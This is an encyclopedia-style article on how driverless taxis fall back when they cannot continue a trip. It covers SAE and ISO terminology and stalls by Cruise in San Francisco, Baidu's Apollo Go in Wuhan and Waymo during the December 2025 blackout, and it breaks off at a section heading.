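# Robotaxi stalls and pull-over maneuvers that harmed or obstructed others

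## What a driverless taxi does when it cannot carry on

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a human driver on board. When it cannot continue a trip, it is programmed to stop where it is, pull over, or stop and request help from a remote human. In San Francisco in 2023, these actions themselves caused harm. A car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A group of Cruise cars stalled in the streets of North Beach because the mobile network was overloaded, and on other occasions robotaxis obstructed fire crews. These cases raise the question of whether a maneuver meant to reduce risk can itself be the harmful act.

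### The driving system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards. J3016 defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what turns up there and signaling, but not choosing the destination. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means the system does all the driving within set limits and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Those limits, called the *operational design domain*, are the area, weather, hours and kinds of road for which the developer designed the system.

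The *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot or should not continue the trip. It is needed when a failure keeps the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves its operational design domain, as when fog sets in around a car designed for clear weather. According to SAE International, driving and falling back are distinct functions, and a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the fallback works well, because the fallback is used only when something has already gone wrong.

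Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons an automated car might need a fallback. They sorted them into faults and disturbances within the car's operating domain, limits of that domain, and events that the designers did not consider. The reasons include software errors, a lost radio connection, flash ice, roadworks and passengers who interfere with the car. They had privately owned cars in mind, but almost all of the list applies to a taxi.

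### What "minimal risk" means

The fallback aims for a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in a footnote to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stop. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and SAE International says that safety is not the document's scope. The document's stated aims support his reading, since it is meant to describe driving automation and imposes no requirements on anyone's system. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car that stops across the doors of a fire station could satisfy it.

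The *minimal risk maneuver* is the movement that brings the car to that condition. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of standard 23793 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes it most fully. The maneuver is a last resort for when the system cannot go on driving. It should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest, and it may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once the maneuver has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. The maneuver does not include emergency braking to avoid a collision, which is a separate function that runs in parallel, or temporary stops by a car that can still drive within its domain.

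People on the street, such as a bus driver behind a motionless robotaxi, cannot tell whether the car has ended its trip or is waiting for an answer from a remote human. Either case is a *stall* if the stop is unplanned and the car does not start moving again on its own.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, which they define as one without unreasonable risk. A stopped car can be in a minimal risk condition and still pose more risk than people would accept. They also don't call a stop a "minimal risk maneuver" if the car makes it without analyzing its surroundings, even though such a stop might end well, as any other movement might.

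Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith found SAE International's definition of "minimal risk condition" circular. If the condition is whatever stop a system can manage in its present state, every system that can stop will always achieve it, and the term no longer separates a good fallback from a poor one. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the term into the *attainable* condition, which is the stop the system can actually reach given its own faults, and the *expected* condition, which is the stop it should reach given the state of the road and the rest of the car.

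If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two coincide, because no driving system could get the car to the shoulder. If instead the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it can still roll and steer, and the shoulder may be free, but the system cannot detect whether the way there is clear, so it stops in the lane. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one. He proposes a minimum requirement that the car stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the rest of the car prevents it. He concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the car is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. That seems a real difficulty for anyone writing a rule, but it hardly affects the deer case, where the fault is plainly in the sensors.

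The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" may be replaced. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved its first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026. A draft amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), changed the term in one table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker assurance.

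### Stopping, pulling over, driving on

Fallbacks differ in how much driving a car in trouble still has to do. ISO divides minimal risk maneuvers into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. A traffic-lane stop can be a straight stop (type 1), which is little more than braking, or an in-lane stop (type 2), in which the car also steers to keep to its lane. The published part of the standard sets requirements and tests for these two types only. The road-shoulder stop (type 3) is covered in a second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*. ISO registered that part as a project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still cited it as a draft two years later. In ordinary usage, "in-lane stop" covers both type 1 and type 2, which both leave the car in the traffic lane.

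An **in-lane stop** requires the least driving. The car must detect what is ahead of it and, on a bend, where its lane runs. It does not have to find a gap in the next lane or judge the distance to the curb, so the maneuver suits a car whose sensors no longer work properly. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor), for which an immediate halt might be right.

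When a driverless taxi stops in its lane, the people most at risk are its passenger and those in the traffic behind, which may hit it. Kröger and Brettin regard a stop in a highway lane as usually unsafe and a stop in a city lane as less critical, because city traffic moves more slowly and drivers there are more used to stopped cars. A city stop can still be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues summarize an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. The researchers who ran it varied how hard the car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe. Such a simulation leaves out what happens after the car stops, when it blocks the lane for all traffic, including fire engines.

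If the driving system fails completely, the vehicle itself can also brake to a controlled stop in its path without it. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy. Although it is technically not a fallback and the result is not a minimal risk condition, the effect on the traffic behind is the same.

In a **pull-over**, the car drives to the edge of the road before stopping. It must find a free space and a clear path to it, and it must correctly detect anyone beside, in front of or underneath the car. When this works, the result is usually better. Kröger and Brettin say that a stop on the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, especially on a highway. SAE International's example of a fallback in a city center is a pull-over in which the car turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance.

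Pulling over helps the passenger and the traffic behind, but it adds risk for people near the car, such as a cyclist coming up on the inside, someone stepping off the curb, or a person already lying in the road. Cruise's car was pulling over when it dragged the pedestrian. City streets also tend to have parked cars where a highway has a shoulder, and Kröger and Brettin foresee that fleets will run short of acceptable space when several vehicles need the roadside.

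The car may drive on to a safer place, such as a parking lot, the next highway exit or its depot. This requires nearly everything an ordinary trip does, although SAE International allows for a "limp-home mode" with reduced speed or range of movement. The system must also judge its own fault correctly, because if it underestimates the damage, it will drive through more streets in that condition. Everyone along the route is exposed to some of the risk, and the passenger is exposed for the whole way. Even a short move can make things worse. Kröger and Brettin list three dangers when a faulty car that has stopped in a highway lane tries to limp to the shoulder: the remote operator's connection may drop midway, the car may swerve into a worse lane, and drivers who expected the car to stay put may misjudge it.

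Nobody has settled what a driverless taxi should do when it cannot carry on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance for the UN rules that lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible responses. The requirements don't prescribe any of them, so the developer decides, and the car has to apply that decision with whatever sensors still work.

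### Help from a distance, and from the street

A driverless taxi often cannot carry on because it has met something that its driving system cannot interpret, though nothing on the car has broken. *Remote assistance* is meant for cases like this, which a person could settle in seconds. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another, the assistant sends a new path around an unannounced construction site. In both cases the automated driving system does the steering and braking throughout. In *remote driving*, a human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, typically with a wheel and pedals at a desk, whereas a remote assistant can work with a mouse and keyboard.

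The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters most when the connection fails. A remote driver who loses the connection loses control of a moving car, which then needs an automatic fallback. A car with remote assistance still has its own driving system, but it requested help because that system could not resolve the situation, so without an answer it may stay where it is. Brettin and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a human is guiding a car through a construction site outside its operational design domain and the connection degrades halfway. The human can then no longer control the car properly, and the driving system was not designed for those conditions. They propose that a car should operate with remote help only where it can still perform an adequate minimal risk maneuver on its own.

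Even with a good connection, the remote human has a hard job. According to Kröger and Brettin, this person must work out why the car stopped, check that the cause has gone, and choose between leaving the car there, returning it to traffic, and moving it elsewhere with reduced function. Most of the information comes from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. The same person may also be responsible for several cars, with long quiet periods interrupted by sudden demands. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, at least until operators gain experience.

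In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that Level 4 is the proper label for the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, if they keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while they wait. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. Level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody on board to do so.

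When remote advice is not enough, somebody has to go to the car. Koopman describes how Cruise used contractors for both jobs. Its remote assistants were in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, while "driverless support specialists" in San Francisco recovered disabled cars, among other tasks. Field staff can do things a remote assistant cannot, such as move a car whose driving system no longer works. But they have to reach the car first, possibly through the traffic it is holding up. Smith says emergency plans should allow for overwhelmed retrieval crews.

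### Who regulates what

Several agencies regulate robotaxi companies in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to drive on public roads without a safety driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the safety of the vehicles and their equipment and oversees recalls. San Francisco issues no permits, although its transportation agency, police and fire department have to deal with the cars that stop in its streets. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least powerful people in this field.

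## Stalls caused by a lost connection

Remote assistance depends on a data link between the car and the operator's staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. Stopping may be sensible at that moment, but the car then needs the connection to get moving again. If the request does not get through the mobile network, or the answer comes late, the car stays stalled in its lane.

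A lost connection can also stop a car that does not need remote assistance. If the developer has programmed the car to end its trip when it loses contact with the company's servers, it may stop on an open road with all its sensors working. Press reports describe the Wuhan stall of 2026 this way, and Cruise's largest known outage of 2022 looks similar. Faster answers would help cars that are waiting for assistance but would not prevent these stalls. To prevent them, developers need a better rule for what the car does when it loses its connection.

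Most faults, such as a flat tire or a dirty sensor, stop one car. A network fault can stop many because robotaxi companies run their fleets on a central cloud with shared systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance, as Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) explains. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault or outside event disables many cars at the same time. Suppose each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in a given 15 minutes. If the stalls were independent, the chance that ten particular cars would all stall in the same 15 minutes would be one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If all ten need the same network to keep moving, the chance is about as high as the chance that the network fails.

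When a lost connection stalls robotaxis, staff can't resolve the stall in the usual way, because they can no longer see the cars or send them a new path. Events that overload a mobile network, such as festivals, also bring crowds, traffic and taxi customers to the same streets.

Stalls are worse on streets with a single usable lane, because traffic cannot pass the stopped car. A robotaxi behind it has to stop too, and may then need remote help to get out, over the same slow link. Once a third car stops behind the second, the second cannot back out either. One car with a real problem can therefore hold up several that have none, and a witness sees a row of identical cars that all seem to have failed.

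### Cruise's outages of 2022

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documentation described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). The cars sat stopped in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were, speak to the passengers, or use the system that lets remote operators steer stopped cars to the side of the road.

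Cruise gave a milder account. Its spokesperson Tiffany Testo said that the cars "were able to move over" thanks to the company's fallback systems. Cruise also said it programs its cars to pull over and turn on their hazard lights when they have a technical problem or meet road conditions they cannot handle. Both accounts may be true, since a car stopped "in the street" could be at the curb. Testo did not answer WIRED's questions about several other times Cruise cars had stopped in traffic.

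In the same month, a Cruise employee alleged in an anonymous letter to the CPUC that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity". The employee wrote that the cars then blocked traffic and could hinder emergency vehicles, and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. Just over two weeks after the May outage, the CPUC gave Cruise its permit to charge for rides. The commission did not say whether it had considered the letter.

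A bigger disruption followed on the night of June 28, when nearly 60 cars across the city lost touch with a Cruise server and became disabled over a 90-minute period, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. Around midnight a driver, Calvin Hu, pulled up behind two of them at an intersection near Golden Gate Park, with another Cruise car stopped in the lane to his right. When the light turned green, none of them moved. He prepared to reverse but found that more Cruise cars had stopped behind him, boxing in his car, another driver and a paratransit bus. After a few minutes he drove over the curbs of the median to get out. He returned on foot and saw someone who appeared to work for Cruise trying to direct traffic around the cars. He estimated that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes.

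The jam that drew public attention that night was at Gough and Fulton streets. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said as many as 20 cars sat motionless for about two hours. Hope (2022), in *Fleet of Driverless Taxis Blocks Street for Hours*, counted around eight in images a Reddit user had posted. A photograph shows only part of an intersection at one moment, so both counts may be right, but 20 is best read as an upper limit. Even the smaller number was enough to block most of the road, with cars filling three of the four lanes according to The Drive's *A swarm of self-driving Cruise taxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*.

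Cruise robotaxis blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees arrived, according to Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*. S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* (2022) reports that Cruise recovered the cars through both remote assistance and manual retrieval. That suggests some of the cars had regained their connection while others still needed a person to drive them.

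WIRED also reported smaller stalls. One night in May, four Cruise cars blocked the intersection where Hu would later be trapped, and the drivers behind them escaped through a small gap at the side. On June 21, a Cruise car stopped in a crosswalk in the Tenderloin district. Two more soon stopped behind it, and a fourth began to drive around them on its own. The cause of these stalls is unclear and may have been unrelated to the network. The Tenderloin case shows that a stopped robotaxi can trap other robotaxis, and that another can get past without help if there is room.

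By July 2022, it was publicly known that one server fault could stop dozens of cars, that the tool for moving them could fail at the same moment, and that the stopped cars could trap other vehicles, including a bus. Smith told WIRED that losing the connection might violate Cruise's permits, because the DMV requires a company to certify that it has a link for "two-way communications" with each car and its passengers. The DMV said it would meet with Cruise to gather more information. WIRED noted that the outages so far appeared to have caused inconvenience but no injuries. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had ridden in the cars, said "scaling is what kills you," because larger fleets run into problems that a demonstration never shows.

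### North Beach and Outside Lands, August 2023

On Friday, August 11, 2023, the day after the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid service in San Francisco, Cruise cars stalled in North Beach. Witnesses quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Cruise cars cause traffic jam in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood* noticed the jam just before 11 p.m. around Vallejo Street, Grant Avenue and Columbus Avenue. Valerie Jacobson, a visitor, saw about ten driverless cars. One was up against a sidewalk shed (a scaffold-like cover over the sidewalk beside a building site) and was maneuvering to get free, with a long line of cars ahead of it. Another had stopped at the top of the hill for no reason she could see.

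Counts of the Cruise cars involved differ slightly. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reports as many as 10 cars on Grant Avenue with their hazard lights on. NBC Bay Area, working from social media videos, reports nearly a dozen. Its description includes cars still maneuvering out of tight spots, which may explain the difference. Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations* reports up to ten cars on two narrow streets, starting just after 11 p.m.

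The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reports that the stall lasted roughly 15 minutes, after which the cars drove on normally. InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed* gives about 20 minutes. A queue clears one car at a time, so the reported duration partly depends on which car a witness was watching. By either account, the stall was much shorter than the one at Gough and Fulton, and the cars' recovery fits a delay in getting instructions better than a broken driving system.

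Cruise at first blamed a large festival, which it said had "posed wireless bandwidth constraints causing delayed connectivity to our vehicles". The festival was Outside Lands, a three-day music event in Golden Gate Park, about four miles from North Beach. San Francisco police confirmed to the Chronicle that the crowd there had overloaded the cellular system.

Aaron Peskin, who represented North Beach and was president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wrote to Cruise that night. Lauren Wilson, a government affairs manager at the company, replied the next morning that, as she understood it, the festival had affected LTE coverage and the "ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars". This explanation is incomplete, because a crowd mostly loads the nearest cell towers and the festival was not in North Beach. Either the congestion spread through parts of the network that both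 districts shared, or North Beach had its own crowds that evening, but it is unclear from the published statements which happened.

Five days after the stall, Cruise changed its account. In KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one of its cars, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then came into contact with the car and delayed it further. Other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers queued behind it. The company still said that "limited bandwidth issues" had slowed the advisers' guidance to several cars, and estimated the whole delay at about 15 minutes.

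KTVU's headline says the festival was not to blame, but Cruise's revised statement only partly supports that. The pedestrian explains why the first car stopped, and the slow connection helps explain why it and others took so long to get moving. Peskin made much the same point, saying that however the cars had become disabled, the staff "couldn't communicate with the vehicles in a timely fashion". The revised account also fits the scene on the street better than the first, since one stopped car can hold up those behind it without each of them failing separately. However, both accounts come from Cruise, and the police confirmed only that the network was overloaded, so the reason each car stopped remains unverified.

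A staff shortage may have added to the delay. SFist (2023) reproduced a local account's post on X, whose owner had heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's vehicle agents were busy and that the response in North Beach would be delayed. If so, better network coverage alone would not have cleared the street at once.

Other Cruise cars stalled near the festival itself. *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that several stalled cars held up people trying to leave the concert. A police officer drove one out of the way but could not take control of the others, and the street had to close.

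Cruise told KTVU that crowds near the park had limited its cars' ability to maneuver. It said its advisers might normally have moved the cars more quickly, but because of the data lag and the "enormous pedestrian crowds", field staff had to move several by hand. The festival caused both the lag and the crowds. Cruise said that it had dealt with the problems and that they did not recur on the Saturday or Sunday, but it did not say what it had changed.

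The stall in North Beach caused no reported injury, but Peskin worried about what could have happened in an emergency. He called the road a "tiny street" and told the Chronicle that emergency vehicles could not have got through. He was also alarmed that moving the cars out of traffic required cell service, which an earthquake could knock out just when the city needed its streets clear.

### Wuhan, March 2026

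The Wuhan stall involved about ten times as many cars as the one in North Beach, and some of them stopped on fast roads. On March 31, 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped across the city. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to the scene with Apollo Go staff.

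Early the next morning, the police said in a notice that multiple cars had stopped in the middle of roads, that the passengers had got out safely, and that nobody was injured. They said the preliminary finding was a system failure whose cause was still under investigation.

The source of the usual figure of 100 cars is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. The police statement, as quoted in Chinese reports, contains no number, which supports Reuters' attribution. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the technology section of the Chinese portal ifeng, gives roughly 80 to 100. Tech Brew puts Apollo Go's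 Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stalled, though that does not show what share of the cars on the road at the time stalled.

Several cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads, elevated expressways without traffic lights, where vehicles passed them on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on the Third Ring Road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. His trip, which usually took about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

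Other passengers had similar trouble getting help. One saw a message on the car's screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent and then left the car unaided. A woman quoted in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* waited until passing traffic police rescued her, and said the company still charged her the full fare. An Apollo Go representative told the same outlet that customer service knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number.

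The press also reported collisions, which the police notice did not mention. Wang describes online videos of vehicles that had hit stopped robotaxis from behind, and 凤凰网科技 reports several such crashes. Collisions without injuries would be consistent with the notice. Rear-end collisions are also an expected danger when a car stops in its lane on a fast road.

The press also went further than the police on the cause. 凤凰网科技 states as fact that the cars lost communication with the cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made them park where they were, but it does not say how it knows this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. What customer service and the automated voice told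 passengers also points to the network. The on-screen message, however, blamed the driving system, and the police phrase "system failure" could cover either. A lost cloud link is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it remains unconfirmed.

If that explanation is correct, the cars may have done what their designers intended, and the fault lies partly in the design. Tech Brew reported that it was unclear why the cars had stayed in their lanes instead of pulling over. Lu said that his car stood in traffic for most of two hours and left the main carriageway once the SOS system had responded. It could apparently still move, and an exit was within reach.

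Baidu has disclosed very little about the stall and made no immediate comment. On its first-quarter earnings call in May, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Robin Li spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name Wuhan. In August Baidu (2026) told investors that "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations" had temporarily reduced its number of rides, and that it had carried out a systematic review of its driving systems and operations. Fully driverless rides fell from 3.2 million in the first quarter to around 1 million in the second. The robotaxi highlights in Baidu's (2026) written results, published the same day, list new cities and permits but contain nothing about the stall.

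Early reports conflicted on whether the service was running. Customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed. But *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial technology site FintecDaily, reported that customer service confirmed on April 1 that all the robotaxis in the city had stopped taking orders. Later evidence supports the second account. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) still described the Wuhan service as suspended at the end of April, and in July 凤凰网科技 found most of the cars parked under covers in remote lots.

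The stall also affected other companies. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews.

Service in Wuhan partly resumed in early August, about four months after the stall. According to FintecDaily, residents could again order cars in outlying areas, including the economic development zone and Caidian district, but not in the busy center. Some users in Caidian placed orders but waited a long time without getting a car. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the fault or how it had fixed it. New user terms dated August 18 list network failure and interrupted communications among the known risks and treat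 placing an order as acceptance of them.

### What a car should be able to do with no link

After the stalls in North Beach, Peskin said that Cruise was considering its own cellular network for its San Francisco fleet. A private network would keep festival crowds from competing with the cars for bandwidth. It would have done little about the June 2022 outage, when the cars lost contact with a Cruise server, because the server itself was down. A backup network also helps only if it survives the event that disables the first, and an earthquake might well cut power to both. Better connections make these stalls rarer, but the cars still need a fallback for when every connection fails.

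A car that loses its connection could drive on. If its sensors work and the road is clear, it does not immediately need remote help, and Cruise told KTVU in 2023 that its cars could operate without it. But nobody can then alert the car to a closed street or talk to a frightened passenger, and the next situation it cannot resolve may stop it somewhere worse. This is a reason to end the trip soon, in a good place, while the car can still drive. On Wuhan's ring roads, even a short drive to an exit would have removed the danger of being hit from behind.

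Zhu thinks cars that lose their connection should ideally pull over to the roadside. Cruise said in 2022 and again in 2023 that its cars would try to move off the road if network problems arose. But a car can't pull over on a street with no free space, and dozens of cars that lose their connection together will need the same curb space. Cars may therefore have to act earlier. A car could avoid single-lane streets when its signal weakens, and a car that detects another robotaxi stopped ahead could turn off before it joins the queue. Both measures would cause some detours and canceled rides, which seems acceptable where the alternative is a blocked street.

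Someone at the scene should also be able to move the car without a server connection. The officer near Golden Gate Park freed one car but failed with the others, so that option was unreliable, at least in practice. Passengers need a way to get help that still works when the driving service fails. In Wuhan the doors still opened, which mattered, but on an elevated expressway that is much less useful than a car that can reach the exit.

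A draft national standard in China would require driving systems to handle a lost connection using only what is on board. This is easiest when the car was driving normally until the connection dropped. It is much harder for a car like the first one in North Beach, which had stopped because there were people around it and its driving system could not resolve the situation. Without an answer from an adviser, such a car must either block the street or move by relying on the same system that could not resolve the situation.

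## Stalls caused by too many requests for help at once

Even with a working connection, a robotaxi may wait a long time for remote help if hundreds of others request it at once. Waymo had this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. The cars appear to have been undamaged, but many stopped at dark intersections because they had requested confirmation that they could cross, and remote staff could not keep up with the requests.

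### The blackout of December 20, 2025

The power company PG&E's outage began at 1:09 p.m. that Saturday, according to Smart Cities Dive. At its peak about two hours later, it affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. PG&E attributed the outage to a fire at a substation. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police directed traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home.

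Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Before crossing, a car sometimes sends a *confirmation check*, Waymo's term for a request that a remote human confirm what the car proposes to do. The car then waits until somebody answers.

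In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages. Any number of human drivers can cross dark intersections without asking anyone. A cautious rule that makes cars ask first causes little disruption when a few cars follow it, but more as the fleet grows.

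Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its fullest account of the timing, a January 30 filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reports that some signals were dark as early as noon, but that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

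Waymo says the requests surged when they did because its cars met more and more unlit signals as the outage lasted into the evening. Darkness might also help explain the timing, since the sun set shortly before 5 p.m. that day and unlit signals are harder to recognize in the dark, but that is conjecture.

The city's records show trouble earlier in the afternoon. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic. City dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m. Both accounts may be right, since a few stopped cars would barely affect fleet-wide figures, but the difference matters for judging when Waymo should have acted.

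The city received most of its reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Some of these reports may have come in late. Suspending service also does not clear the streets immediately, because a car on its way to a depot may have to cross more dark intersections and send another request for help. Parking nearby avoids this if the car can find a space.

Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He said Waymo complied. In its blog post, Waymo instead attributed the suspension to the length of the outage and the city's advice to stay off the streets. The timing of the mayor's call is unclear, so he may have prompted the suspension or only helped get the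 cars cleared sooner.

### How many cars stopped

Waymo at first refused to give a number. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the transcript of a January 9 session, records administrative law judge Robert Mason asking whether even a total was confidential. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, said it was a trade secret because anyone could combine it with a map of the dark signals to learn how the company uses its fleet. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the total three weeks later.

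According to the January filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local transport planning agency, later wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

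In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the others manually, and the Transportation Authority counted 63 such cases. Waymo says some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The total is a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and says that determining whether a car needed help often requires expert review. But the total also counts a forty-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. SFMTA says the city has no access to the detailed reports on how long the stops lasted or where they happened. It asked for this information to plan for the next emergency.

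From calls and staff reports, SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one driverless car. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or train run by Muni, the city's transit service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks many incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

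Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded as well. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The cars also held up fire crews and an ambulance that day, so the city needed quick answers from Waymo. In an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

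### Did the mobile network fail too?

Axios reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. If so, the stalls during the blackout would have more in common with those in North Beach and Wuhan. Smith considered this possibility in an essay written before Waymo gave its explanation. He also suggested that staff might have been able to reach the cars but had no recommendation the cars would accept, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly.

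The evidence suggests that the cars stalled while their requests for help waited in a queue. Waymo recorded a surge in requests, so many cars could still send them. Nearly all the stops ended with the car driving on, and the company could direct its fleet to park. These facts rule out a complete loss of contact across the fleet, though they all come from Waymo.

A weak network could still have made the queue worse. If a car's video arrives slowly, the assistant takes longer to handle its request, and the other cars in the queue wait longer. Cell towers on backup batteries can also fail hours after the power goes out, which would fit the late start of the surge. Connection records from the cars would show whether a weak network contributed to the delays.

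Other companies' cars provide little basis for comparison. Tesla told the CPUC that the outage had not affected its cars in San Francisco, but those cars had human drivers.

### How the queue builds up

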